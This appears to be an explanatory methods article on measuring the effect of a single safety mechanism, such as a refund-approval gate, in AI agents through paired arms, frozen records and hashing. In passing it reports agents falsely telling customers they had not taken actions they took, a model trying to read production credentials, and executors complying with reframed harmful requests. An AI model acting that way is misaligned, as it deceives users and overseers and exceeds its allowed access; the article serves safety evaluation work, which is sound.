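# Isolating the effect of one safety mechanism in an AI agent: controlled comparisons with shared inputs and shared intermediate results

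## What does it mean to isolate one safety mechanism?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes actions through other software, such as sending messages, editing files or paying out money. Developers usually add safety mechanisms, which are parts of the program meant to prevent harmful actions. Examples include a filter on incoming text, a list of permitted tools, or a second model that reviews each action before it happens. Isolating one mechanism means measuring how much harm it prevents while everything else in the system stays the same.

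Isolating one mechanism takes deliberate work because safety mechanisms tend to be used together. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that, among the existing agent projects it compared, every project that ran its agent in a container (a sealed-off environment on the host machine) also had a policy engine, a component that checks actions against rules. Only 23% of the projects without containers had one. Anybody who compared harm across those projects could not tell whether the container or the policy engine was responsible for a difference.

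### A refund agent

Most agents work in stages. A language model reads some input and proposes a tool call, a structured request for other software to do something. A check then allows or blocks the call, and an executor carries it out if allowed.

For example, a shop might handle refund requests by e-mail. A reader model extracts the order number, amount and complaint from each e-mail, and a planner model decides whether to propose a refund. An approval gate then checks the proposal against the shop's rules and admits or blocks it. The rules require that the order exists, is less than thirty days old and has not already been refunded. If the gate admits the refund, an executor writes it to a ledger and the shop sends the money. Some senders request refunds they are not entitled to.

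The gate is the mechanism under test. An experiment on it compares two or more versions of the agent, called arms. In the baseline arm, the gate is off or has no effect. The reader and the planner are upstream of the gate because data flows from them to it, and the executor is downstream. The ledger is a state store, which is anything that keeps information between steps or runs, such as a database, a file or an agent's memory.

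The outcome is what the experimenter measures at the end. The main outcome here is whether a wrongful refund reached the ledger. The experimenter must also measure whether the gate stopped a refund that the shop owed, because a gate that blocks every refund would score perfectly on wrongful refunds alone.

Both outcomes should be read from the ledger, not from what the agent tells the customer. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) describes the closest published system to the refund agent, a simulated retail bank in which AI agents could refund fees, process loan withdrawals and make transfers under a written manual. In 26% of the 287 episodes in which an agent broke a rule, it also told the customer it had not taken the action it had just taken. Someone reading only the conversations would have recorded those cases as correct refusals. The percentage is approximate because two AI judges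 made the count and Huyut checked a sample by hand.

### Last week against this week

An obvious way to test the gate is to switch it on and watch the incident rate. Suppose 1,000 e-mails led to 60 wrongful refunds last week, without the gate, and a different 1,000 led to 20 this week, with it. The gate may not account for the whole difference of 40.

But a lot may have changed besides the gate. This week's e-mails came from different people, and fewer of them may have been trying to cheat. A language model's output is partly random, so the planner might have proposed something else even for an identical e-mail. Somebody may have reworded a prompt or changed the retry rules, which set how often the agent tries again after a failed call. The ledger also holds another week of entries, so a repeat claim that would have passed earlier now fails.

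A model's harness, which some papers call a scaffold, is the software around it, including its prompts, tools, retry rules and checks. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, avoids the harnesses in commercial products because they differ in their retry policies and often change between releases, and nobody can reproduce an old score after the harness changes.

Most of the evidence on how much such settings could matter comes from coding agents, and nearly all of it from preprints. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from spring 2026 in three harnesses on the same 100 software bugs, twice each. The minimal harness gave the model its full history and never retried a failed tool call. The improved one compressed the history, offered fewer tools and retried failures up to three times. The full one added self-checks,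 validation of the output, rollback to earlier states and stricter permissions. The table gives the percentage of bugs each combination of model and harness fixed.

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness moved a given model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a given harness moved it by only 2.5 to 5. Each of the three models also came first in one of the harnesses. Zhang and colleagues count six reversals of order between pairs of models, though three depend on a gap of half a point, equivalent to one bug fixed in one of the two runs.

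The paper argues for a position, and it measures whether agents fix bugs, not whether they do harm. A bigger difficulty for studying safety mechanisms is that the step from the improved harness to the full one changed the permission rules together with the self-checks, validation and rollback. GLM-5.1 gained nine points from that step, but we can't tell from the grid which change caused the gain. Zhang and colleagues name experiments that switch one layer at a time as the natural extension.

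Other studies find smaller or different effects. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared three harnesses with a simple reference harness, using four models and 58 chains of coding requests. None of the three raised the score for any model, and five of the twelve comparisons showed a clear loss. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the harness mainly affected how many tokens (fragments of words) a model used. One model used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports scores from 33.6% to 53.6% across harnesses for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for later Claude models, so the spread may be shrinking as models improve. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) changed a single harness setting in simulated retail customer service, which is closer to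 the refund agent, and GPT-4o went from solving 10 tasks to solving 6, out of only 15.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is the largest study of how the harness affects safety scores, with six models and 60,112 scored evaluations. The harness explained 0.5% of the variation in the results, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. But the harness had large and opposite effects on some individual models. On questions that test whether a model flatters its user, a harness that splits each task among several model calls lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras also found that the splitting step usually dropped the multiple-choice options before passing a question on. This defect seems to have changed the safety scores, even though the splitting step would not normally be considered a safety setting.

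So the effect of the surrounding software depends on the model and the task, and nobody can look it up beforehand. If the shop's prompts and retry rules change between the two weeks, its estimate of the gate's effect will be off by an unknown amount in an unknown direction.

### The same e-mail, with and without the gate

The shop wants to know how the gate affects the outcome for each e-mail. Y1 is the outcome with the gate on and Y0 is the outcome with it off, where 1 means a wrongful refund and 0 means none. The gate's effect on that e-mail is Y1 − Y0, which equals −1 if the gate stopped a wrongful refund and 0 if it made no difference. In normal operation, only one of the two outcomes happens. An e-mail that arrived this week was handled with the gate on, so its outcome without the gate is a counterfactual, an outcome under conditions that did not occur.

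The comparison between weeks fills this gap with other people's e-mails. Added up over all the e-mails, it comes to:

(this week with the gate − last week without it) = (this week with − this week without) + (this week without − last week without)

The first bracket on the right is the gate's effect, and the second is the effect of everything else that changed. Suppose this week's e-mails would have led to 30 wrongful refunds without the gate. Then −40 = −10 − 30, so the gate prevented 10 wrongful refunds and the other 30 disappeared for unrelated reasons. The shop can't calculate this split, because its logs contain the 60 and the 20 but not the 30 refunds that would have occurred without the gate.

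To isolate the effect of a gate, an experimenter can save the planner's proposal and send the identical proposal through the agent twice, once with the gate and once without. This comes much closer to a true with-and-without comparison than medicine can, since a doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it. Running the whole agent twice is not as good because, as Han (2026) points out in *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, the models upstream of the gate would write something different the second time, and any change in the outcome could come from that.

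Han therefore replayed each run up to the step where one mechanism acts and continued it from there in three ways: unchanged, with the mechanism broken, and with it restored. The systems were small teams of agents that had to reach a verdict from several reports, and one of the mechanisms decided which reports should count. With that mechanism broken, the team still gave the right answer in 43 of 72 cases. In one of them, the broken step counted two copies of the same news story as independent evidence, but a later agent merged the copies. The same could happen with the refund agent. If the planner happened to turn down every bad request, a broken gate would produce no wrongful refunds, and the final count would not reveal the fault. The experimenter therefore needs a record of the gate's decisions as well as the outcome.

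In Huyut's bank, four models each handled the same 156 cases with and without a reviewer, which makes 624 pairs. The reviewer was a second copy of the agent's model that had the bank's manual and approved or blocked every action and message. Rule violations fell from 9.6% without the reviewer to 6.4% with it, and refusals of legitimate requests barely changed (1.6% without, 1.4% with). The effect varied widely by type of case. On disputed payments, the share of correct cases rose from 69% to 88%, but on the rule about withdrawing from a loan within 14 days it stayed at 67%, probably because the reviewer miscounted the days just as the agent did.

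In 24 of the pairs, the agent broke a rule only in the run without the reviewer, and in 4 pairs only in the run with it. A reviewer that can only block cannot break a rule itself, so in those four pairs either the agent's own output varied between the runs, or the agent read the reason for a block and then tried something worse. Huyut ran the agent from the start in each arm, so the fall to 6.4% is a total effect, which includes the agent's reactions as well as the direct effect of the blocking. This is one author's result, from a synthetic bank and four mid-sized models.

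### Where the method comes from

By the 1920s, agricultural researchers were repeating the maxim that an experiment should ask one question at a time. In *The arrangement of field experiments*, Fisher (1926) called this wholly mistaken. He argued that one question often can't be answered until another has been raised, so a well-planned set of questions works better. The same objection applies to safety mechanisms, since a gate may look useless next to a cautious planner but indispensable next to a careless one. Isolating the gate therefore shows only what it adds to the rest of the system as it now stands.

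In machine learning, removing one part of a system and measuring the change is usually called ablation, a term from surgery. The French physiologist Pierre Flourens (1794–1867) removed parts of animals' nervous systems and observed what the animals could no longer do. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, is generally credited with bringing the term to the field in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. Engineers had built every component of those systems but did not know how much each one contributed to the whole. In *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science*, Langley (1988) considered machine learning fortunate because its researchers control a wide range of factors, much as physicists and chemists do.

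Ablation only works if the system still runs without the part. If an executor waits for the gate's approval before paying out, deleting the gate would stop all payouts, so the baseline arm needs a gate that approves everything.

### The four parts of the design

To isolate the gate, an experimenter gives every arm the same e-mails (shared inputs). The experimenter records the outputs of the reader and the planner once and gives every arm the same unchangeable record (frozen outputs). Each arm starts with its own identical copy of the ledger, so a refund in one arm cannot affect another (fresh state). Before anything runs, the experimenter writes down which differences the gate should cause and which quantities should be equal across arms (predictions made in advance).

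Published experiments already use parts of this approach. *AgenticECO* (2026), a study of agents that repair chip designs, sealed its cases with hashes before any method ran. A hash is a digital fingerprint that reveals any later change to a file. The study also started each method in a fresh session, because a model might otherwise find an earlier repair in the working files, local memory or command history.

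Failed predictions can be the most useful. Huyut predicted in writing that the reviewer would make the agent refuse more legitimate requests, but it did not. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), which tests when an agent should act and when it should hold back, registered a prediction that the gain would be smaller for a less capable model. The gain was larger, a result that the registered plan had said would count against the proposed explanation.

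## What exactly is the one thing that changes?

Running the same proposal with and without the gate isolates the gate's effect only if nothing else differs between the arms. In an experiment, the treatment is the difference whose effect is being measured. Installing a gate usually changes other parts of the agent too, so "gate on against gate off" is usually more than a single treatment, and any of those other changes could affect the number of wrongful refunds.

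### What comes along with a gate

A developer who adds a gate may also add a sentence to the planner's prompt saying that a check will review every refund. That sentence alone might lead the planner to propose fewer doubtful refunds, because the wording of a prompt can have a large effect. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models access to tools holding sensitive records and tried to get them to make forbidden tool calls. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 31% of its runs with a neutral prompt, and in 73% when the prompt had a few extra sentences about checking that each action was authorised. If the shop adds the gate and the sentence together, it may credit the gate with an improvement that came from the sentence.

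Announcing enforcement to the planner could also make it less careful. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a prompt that did not mention any enforcement. It identified a manipulation attempt, reasoned that the tools had their own access controls, and then tried to read four production credentials.

The gate also adds delay, which can push a call past its time limit and trigger the retry rules. The executor may then pay the same refund twice.

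If the gate uses a language model, the arm with the gate also has an extra model call. Gringras tried to separate the effect of extra calls from that of their prompts, using 300 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias. Extra steps with neutral wording changed each model's score by at most 3.4 points. Strongly worded instructions to look for bias lowered every model's score, by 2.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mistral Large, because the models abandoned correct answers. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, instructions to look for misconceptions raised every score, but the neutral steps alone also raised Llama 4's score from 69.0% to 79.3%. An extra call can therefore matter too, although Gringras concludes that only the wording does.

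A gate also changes the messages the planner receives. When the gate blocks an action, the planner gets an error instead of a confirmation, and it may try again with a smaller amount or another order number.

Finally, a gate may require proposals in a particular format, and the scoring program may not read all formats equally well. In Gringras's study, Gemini 3 Pro seemed to become 7 points less safe on multiple-choice questions when it worked in a loop of written reasoning steps. But the share of answers that the scoring program could not read had risen from 3.7% to 11.9%, and the program counted those answers as unsafe. Without them, the model was 0.1 points safer in the loop. In another check, a keyword-based scorer found 32.1 points more needless refusals in the task-splitting harness, while a language model judging the same responses found only 1.2 points more.

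### Listing the differences

The experimenter can find such differences by saving each arm's full configuration and comparing the files line by line. The files should include every prompt, the tool list, the model version and its settings, the limits on tokens, time and retries, the messages the gate can return, and the scoring program. Small settings are easy to overlook. Gringras's registered plan allowed 1,024 tokens per answer in the baseline arm and 2,048 in the arms with a harness. A configuration error then set all of them to 1,024, which accidentally removed this difference.

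Two arms with matching settings can still send different text to the model, so comparing configurations isn't enough. Gringras kept the model, the questions and the temperature (the setting for randomness) the same, and described the structure of the harness as the only variable. It took a trace of 1,285 model calls to find that the multiple-choice options were being dropped and reached at most 4% of the calls that worked on parts of a question. The experimenter should also run a few e-mails through both arms and compare what each component received.

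The shop then removes each unwanted difference between the arms. It can put the announcement in both prompts or in neither, make the baseline arm wait as long as the gate would take, and require the same format from the planner in both. Using saved proposals removes several of these differences, since the planner has finished writing before the arms separate. The shop still has to decide whether the planner's prompt mentions the gate during recording, because the saved proposals will reflect that choice.

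The remaining difference is the treatment, and the experimenter should be able to state it in one sentence. For the refund agent, that sentence could be "The gate applies the three refund rules to a saved proposal, and the executor pays only the refunds that the gate admits." If the agent keeps running after a block and receives an error message, the sentence has to mention the message.

Sometimes the whole package is the right treatment to test. If the shop is deciding whether to buy a finished gate, the delay and the announcement belong in the test because the shop would be buying them too. But the measured effect then belongs to the whole package, not to the rules alone. A checker can also combine a model with written rules, and at least one published ablation has separated the two.

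### Four ways to switch the gate off

The treatment also depends on what "off" means. The table gives four possible baseline arms for the refund agent.

| Baseline arm | What happens to a proposal | What the comparison with the working gate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gate deleted | It goes straight to the executor | What does adding the whole component change? |
| Gate admits everything | The gate approves it without applying the rules | What do the rules change once the component is in place? |
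| Observe mode | The gate applies the rules and records its decision, but lets the proposal through | What does acting on the decisions change? |
| Random sham | The sham blocks it or admits it at random, at the real gate's overall rate | Does it matter which proposals the gate blocks? |

Deleting the gate removes its side effects along with its decisions. Deletion is the right baseline for a team that doesn't have a gate yet, as long as the executor can run without one. A gate that admits everything keeps the component in place, but it may return a result faster than a working gate because it skips the checking.

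In observe mode, the gate still runs its checks, so the delay and any model calls remain. It records which proposals it would have blocked, so the experimenter can see its mistakes even where no harm followed. The planner must not be able to read those records, and the gate must not change the ledger, for instance by marking an order as reviewed. The shop can also compare observe mode with deletion to measure the side effects separately. The difference between deletion and observe mode, plus the difference between observe mode and the working gate, equals the total effect of adding the gate.

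A sham gate, which blocks the same number of proposals at random, is a useful comparison because a gate can prevent harm just by blocking a lot. Suppose 60 of 1,000 proposals are wrongful refunds. One gate blocks 50 proposals, 40 of them wrongful refunds. A sham that blocks 50 would stop 3 wrongful refunds on average, so the gate's selection accounts for about 37 of the 40. A cruder gate blocks 500 proposals and stops 33 wrongful refunds. Its sham would stop 30 on average, so this gate barely distinguishes good requests from bad ones. If both gates were compared only with a gate that admits everything, they would look similar, with 40 and 33 wrongful refunds prevented.

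When the proposals are saved, the shop can calculate the sham's average result without running it. With a live agent, the shop has to run the sham because the agent may respond to any block, including a mistaken one. The sham should then return the same error message as the real gate.

### Observe and enforce modes in the GAP benchmark

Cartagena and Teixeira's GAP benchmark, run in February 2026, used two of these baselines. It tested six models in six regulated fields, such as finance and education, and produced 17,420 data points. The simulated tools returned invented personal data. The baselines were unmonitored mode, in which the agent had no enforcement layer, and observe mode, in which the layer checked every tool call and logged violations but did not intervene. In enforce mode, the layer blocked forbidden calls, returned a denial message and removed personal data from the tools'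 results.

The benchmark scored attempts before the enforcement layer could act on them, so a blocked call still counted against the model. The share of runs without a forbidden attempt differed by at most 2.7 percentage points between unmonitored and observe mode for any model under neutral prompts. Observe mode doesn't change the model's input, so a difference of this size is probably due to chance. The difference between unmonitored and enforce mode was at most 4.5 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Each group had only about 252 runs, too few to reliably detect an effect smaller than 10 to 13 points.

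Cartagena and Teixeira detected no deterrent effect, but their measure could hardly have shown one. A model learned of the enforcement only when it was denied a call, and by then the run already counted as unsafe because it contained a forbidden attempt. The only possible earlier sign was a permitted call that returned data with parts missing. We therefore learn little from this result about whether a gate deters an agent that knows about it. To test for deterrence, an experimenter could announce the gate in one arm, or count the attempts that follow the first denial. Cartagena and Teixeira leave behaviour after a denial to future work, though they noticed that some models stopped while others tried again through different tools.

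Enforcement clearly reduced leakage, meaning runs in which the model attempted a forbidden call and personal data then appeared in its text. Under neutral prompts, leakage fell for all six models, by 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 31 for GLM-4.7. Enforce mode both blocked the calls and removed the data, so we can't tell how much each contributed. A factorial design, which runs every combination of the two, could separate their effects.

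The three modes were also run separately, and the model produced its own tool calls in each, so the comparison is between groups of runs rather than between outcomes of the same call. Applying the enforcement rules to the calls recorded in observe mode would show which calls the layer would stop, but not how the model would react.

### Splitting a bundled comparison

Extra arms can help separate changes that an earlier comparison mixed together. Researchers often send a harmful request directly to a model, send it again through a pipeline in which one model plans and another executes, and attribute any difference to the pipeline. *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that several things may change between those two arms: the request may be in ordinary business language instead of openly harmful terms, the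 planner may refuse or rewrite it, and the executor's prompt may state that the planner has already approved the task.

They tested 30 harmful scenarios under five conditions. Four of the conditions introduce these changes one at a time, and the table gives the percentage of runs in each of those four in which a language-model judge found that the executor complied. The fifth sent the openly harmful request through the full pipeline.

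| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful request, sent directly | 43.3 | 17.8 | 8.9 | 35.6 |
| Business language, sent directly | 64.4 | 25.6 | 23.3 | 50.0 |
| Business language, through a planner | 41.1 | 25.6 | 27.8 | 41.1 |
| Same, with a statement of approval | 43.3 | 8.9 | 38.9 | 56.7 |

For GPT-4o-mini, business language raised compliance by 21 points and the planner lowered it by 23. The first and last rows are identical, so comparing only those two arms would suggest that the pipeline makes no difference.

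The planner seems to have helped mainly by refusing. GPT-4o-mini complied in 6.3% of runs when the planner refused and in 78.6% when the planner wrote out steps. Liu and colleagues compare the 78.6% with the 64.4% in the table and suggest that a planner's steps can make the executor more compliant. I don't think the comparison supports this, since the planner probably refused the most blatant requests and wrote steps for those that an executor would have accepted anyway.

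Each of the three changes still alters several things at once. The business versions also differ from the originals in length, detail and apparent legitimacy, and nobody checked that the harmful result requested was the same in each scenario. The effect of approval depends heavily on one sentence. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with an instruction to evaluate the task independently, compliance fell from 60.0% to 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and from 60.0% to 23.3% for DeepSeek. The table's columns aren't fully comparable either, because Claude worked with a different planner from the other three models.

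With only 30 scenarios, none of the twelve individual contrasts stayed significant after correction for multiple tests. Liu and colleagues then added 84 scenarios adapted from other benchmarks. In the combined set, business language raised compliance by 16 to 24 points for GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and DeepSeek, and made almost no difference for Claude. The size of these effects is uncertain because other judge models gave compliance rates up to 28 points lower.

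Gringras's study had another bundled difference, because the splitting harness also dropped the multiple-choice options from some model calls. Gringras found this by accident, according to *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a first-person account of the study. In the March 2026 version of the paper, which has 62,808 observations (another version has 60,112), the harness lowered the share of safe answers from 72.8% to 65.5%, which looked like an effect of the architecture. Giving every model call the options recovered 89% of the loss for Claude Opus 4.6, 73% for Mistral Large 2, 64% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 40% for GPT-5.2, on samples of 200 to 700 cases per model.

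A separate experiment with 4,400 observations tested the effect of answer format by giving five models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. On BBQ, they gave safe answers 83.0% of the time with options and 99.2% without. Lenient scoring of open-ended answers is an unlikely explanation for that gap, because scores on a general-knowledge test fell from 85.4% with options to 76.2% without. Within either format, the splitting harness typically changed scores by less than 2 points.

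Gringras ran 18 falsification tests on this format experiment, specifying beforehand what result would count against the finding in each. The tests checked for lenient scoring, evasive answers, leftover traces of the options and software errors. Fifteen passed and three passed in part. In one of the partial passes, models that had to choose an answer to an open-ended question were safe in only 12 of 20 trials, so part of the gap may come from models avoiding a choice. The tests don't cover the main set of 62,808 observations. Claude Opus 4.6 was the auditor for five of the six tests of lenient scoring, but it was also one of the models in the study and had helped build the study's software.

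There is good evidence that the lost options caused much of the drop, but they may not explain all of it, because restoring them recovered less than half of the loss for GPT-5.2. Gringras attributes the rest to the splitting itself, which is hard to reconcile with the tiny differences within each format.

### Is access to tools a single variable?

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested how Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B handled requests for bank transfers. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger sum. In one arm, the model could only write text. In two others, it had a transfer tool, and the software blocked forbidden transfers in one arm and let them through in the other. Yu and colleagues say they changed only whether tools were available. On ambiguously worded requests, Llama with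 tools broke the rules in 85% of runs and Mistral with tools in 76%.

The text-only arm couldn't produce such violations, because a model without a transfer tool can't make a forbidden transfer. Yu and colleagues instead scored that arm on whether the model's advice broke the rules. Llama's never did, but Mistral's did in up to 18% of runs, depending on the type of request. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports perfect compliance for both. Because the arms differ in both the tools and the outcome measured, subtracting one rate from the other doesn't give the effect of tools.

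The two arms with tools are also hard to compare. Yu and colleagues state that the model received identical observations in both, and they set the temperature to 0 to remove randomness. But in their published example, the model's first action was to transfer $1,000 in one arm and $2,000 in the other. Nothing could have been blocked before the first action, so either the model saw different text or its output varied despite the temperature setting.

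They also report that Llama attempted violations in 82% of runs with complex requests but completed them in only 41%, and they attribute the difference to blocking. But both rates may be calculated over all 100 runs with tools, half of which had blocking. Only the 50 runs without blocking could then have contained a completed violation, which could explain why 41% is exactly half of 82%.

Even with a common outcome, giving the model access to tools would change several things at once. It adds tool descriptions to the prompt, replaces prose with structured calls, gives the model results to react to over several turns, and gives its output consequences. A bank choosing between an assistant that advises and one that moves money can treat these changes as one package. Testing the narrower claim that the power to act makes a model break rules would require another arm, in which the model receives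 the same tool descriptions and uses the same call format, but its prompt states that no transfer will follow. The experimenter could then apply the $1,000 rule to the first call in both arms.

Cartagena and Teixeira scored a model's text and its tool calls in the same run. Even with safety instructions in the prompt, 219 runs contained both a forbidden call and a refusal in the final text. In some of them, the model may have looked at the data before refusing, but all 219 would have passed a test of the text alone.

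## How are inputs and intermediate results shared between arms?

The reader and the planner may write different text each time they run, so the arms must share more than a configuration. They can share only the task inputs, the task inputs and the recorded outputs of every stage before the gate, or a partly finished run that each arm then continues.

### Three levels of sharing

With shared inputs, both arms receive the same 1,000 e-mails, and each arm runs the whole agent on them. Any difference between the arms can't be due to different customers, but it can still be due to random variation in the reader and planner or to anything that changes between runs. In *TRACE* (2026), a study of agents that follow a moving target, a gate at first seemed to lower a score by about one point. The researchers then ran both arms at the same time on the same machines, along with pairs of arms that had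 identical settings. The difference between the arms with and without the gate was now no larger than the difference between identical arms, and the researchers traced the original result to the order in which the arms had run.

With frozen outputs, only the gate and the executor run twice, on the same recorded proposals, so the upstream models cannot cause a difference between the arms. This option also needs the least computation. Two arms with shared inputs need 2,000 planner runs, while frozen outputs need 1,000, and testing five more versions of the gate adds none. However, the experimenter can't see how the planner would respond to a block.

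With a restored run, the experimenter saves the agent's state partway through a task, then restores it in each arm and lets both continue. The arms share the same history up to that point, and the planner can still respond to the gate. The saved state must include everything that could affect the continuation. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) saves the agent's tools, memory and environment as well as the conversation, which keeps them consistent with each other and avoids rerunning the early turns. The continuations still vary randomly, so one per arm is rarely enough. *RESCUE* (2026), which evaluates safety monitors for robots, restores each saved state several times for each possible intervention and estimates the chance of success from all the continuations.

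| What the arms share | What can no longer explain a difference | What still can | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Different e-mails | Random variation in every model, changes over time | A full run for each arm |
| Frozen outputs | Anything upstream of the gate | Faults in copying, variation in the gate itself | The planner cannot respond to the gate |
| Restored run | Different histories before the arms separate | Random variation afterwards | Saving the complete state, and repeated continuations |

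Frozen records also make it easy to correct a comparison later. *FactGate* (2026) compared four ways of limiting how much data an agent can obtain, and a reviewer objected that the arms handled refused queries differently. The researchers replayed the same three fixed query orders through all four arms under a single refusal policy. Only one arm's result changed, and only slightly (it admitted 59 queries instead of 58 in the natural order), so both conclusions held.

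### How to freeze, hash and replay a record

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into a 64-character fingerprint, or hash, so the experimenter can check that two arms received the same record by comparing the hashes. For the refund agent, the procedure has eight steps.

1. Choose the e-mails before seeing any results, and save the list with its hash.
2. Run the reader and the planner once on each e-mail.
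3. Record everything the gate will receive, together with the model version, prompts and settings that produced it.
4. Compute the hash of the record and store it in a separate place.
5. Make the record read-only.
6. Give each arm its own copy, and check the copy's hash before the arm starts.
7. Run the arm, and write its decisions to a new file.
8. Check the copy's hash again. If any check fails in either arm, discard the results of both arms for that e-mail.

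Choosing the e-mails in advance stops the experimenter from picking examples with convenient results. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026), the researchers fixed a set of 64 steps from an agent benchmark before they ran any guard on the edited versions. They had already looked at the benchmark's labels and some earlier guard outputs, though, and they caution that a fixed set isn't necessarily representative.

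The record should contain what the gate actually receives, which may differ from what the design suggests. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) studied a search agent whose software hid any document the agent had already seen. The study therefore took its list of documents from the log of what the software had shown the agent, because the top ten search results would have differed.

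Recording the model's details matters because nobody can reconstruct them afterwards. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (2026) sent the same cases through a third-party service that gives access to language models, but its saved files lacked the response identifiers and the name of the model that had actually answered. It could therefore treat the results only as a snapshot of the service, not as findings about particular models.

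A version label can't replace a hash of the input. In one configuration of *ReplayLens* (2026), a method for auditing how agents use the outcomes of their actions, the researchers rebuilt the model's inputs and matched all 144 stored hashes in each run. Assembling the inputs differently produced no matches. Five other configurations list the same source versions but have no input hashes, so nobody can check their inputs this way.

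The experimenter must also decide whether to hash the exact text or a standardised version. *StateGuard* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) standardised the values in each table and sorted its rows before hashing, so that tables with the same content matched regardless of row order. This would suit a gate made of written rules. A gate that uses a language model may respond to the order of the fields, so the experimenter should hash the exact text.

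A stored record's name should not depend on the arm, or each arm could end up with its own version of the record. *StatePortal* (2026), a method for testing interactive software, names its saved states only by task, model and random seed. It also checks that the two arms have matching starting points before computing any difference between them.

### One refund proposal in two arms

Suppose a customer asks for $80 back on order 5017, which is 41 days old. The planner proposes the refund, which would break the shop's thirty-day rule. The experimenter records the proposal, the ledger and the date the planner ran, then computes a hash of the record. Each arm receives a copy of the record, and a program checks that all 64 characters of the copy's hash match those of the original hash.

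In the arm with the working gate, the gate blocks the proposal and no refund reaches the ledger, so Y1 is 0. In the baseline arm, the gate admits everything and the executor pays $80, so Y0 is 1. The gate's effect on this e-mail is 0 − 1 = −1. Both copies of the record still have the original hash at the end, so the experimenter keeps the pair.

The result could be wrong if the two arms used the same copy of the proposal. Parts of a program often share an object instead of duplicating it, so a change made by one part appears in all of them. Suppose the gate blocks a refund by setting its amount to zero. If the arm with the gate runs first, the baseline arm receives a proposal to refund $0. It pays nothing, Y0 becomes 0, and the gate seems to have had no effect. If the baseline arm runs first, the measured effect is −1, which is correct. Repeating the experiment with the arm with the gate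 first would reproduce the error every time.

Making a file read-only doesn't stop a program from changing the data after loading it into memory. Each arm therefore has to load its own copy, and the final hash check has to cover the copy in memory. The gate should write its decision to a new object instead of changing the proposal.

If a pair fails the check, the experimenter has to discard the results of both arms, since one arm's result can't be compared with anything on its own. But discarding pairs can bias the experiment. The faulty gate changes only the proposals it blocks, so discarding every mismatch would remove exactly the e-mails the gate affected. If more than a few pairs fail, the experimenter should repair the fault and rerun all the pairs.

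The two arms' records should match before the gate acts, but some should differ afterwards. *AutoTuneBench* (2026) measures how well agents tune the software that runs language models. One of its arms was supposed to receive extra feedback but reproduced the other arm's run byte for byte, which showed that the feedback had never reached the prompt. Similarly, if the refund arms match on every e-mail even though some proposals break the rules, the gate probably never ran.

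### Where to cut the pipeline

The arms should split just before the first point where the mechanism under test can act. For the refund gate, this is between the planner's proposal and the gate. If the arms split earlier, the planner would run separately in each one and add random variation. If they split after the gate's decision, both would receive a record that already contains the gate's effect, and the experiment would show no difference.

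A mechanism may act earlier than its place in the pipeline suggests. If installing the gate adds a sentence to the planner's prompt, and the shop wants to test the sentence and the gate together, the arms have to stop sharing results before the planner runs. The enforcement layer that Cartagena and Teixeira tested also removed personal data from tool results, so it could act each time a tool returned something.

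*AgentSentry* (2026), a defence against malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, makes its cut just after new material enters the model's context and before the agent's next action. This suits a mechanism that judges the next action in light of that material. A filter that removes suspicious material would need a slightly earlier cut, before the material reaches the model.

The record must include everything from before the cut that the mechanism uses. The refund gate reads the ledger and today's date as well as the proposal. If one arm ran just before midnight and the other just after, an order could be 29 days old in one and 30 days old in the other. The experimenter should give both arms the recorded date instead of letting them read the clock.

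When an agent makes several proposals per task, the gate may block any of them. The arms remain identical until the first block, provided that the gate changes nothing when it admits a proposal, for example by adding a delay or a note on the order. The experimenter can therefore run the agent once in observe mode, stop at the first proposal the gate would block and start both arms from there. If the gate would block something in 50 of the 1,000 e-mails, only those 50 need separate continuations, because the gate has no effect on the other 950.

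### Identical pages with different ways to find them

With some treatments, the arms can share inputs but not intermediate results. Cochran (2026), in *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases*, tested whether an agent could answer questions more cheaply if it had short page summaries and a search tool in addition to a large index. The study didn't test a safety mechanism, but Cochran took unusual care to keep the arms alike.

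Cochran made four versions of the 709-page knowledge base. The first was the original, the second had a smaller index, the third also had a one-line summary on every page, and the fourth added the search tool. Cochran saved each version under a read-only tag in Git, a system that tracks changes to files. A program then confirmed that the main text of all 709 pages was byte-for-byte identical in all four. Cochran also registered the hash of the 40 test questions before the main runs. Cochran ran each question twice on every version under each of three sets of rules about which tools the agent could use, for 960 runs in total. Every run used a new session of Claude Opus 4.8.

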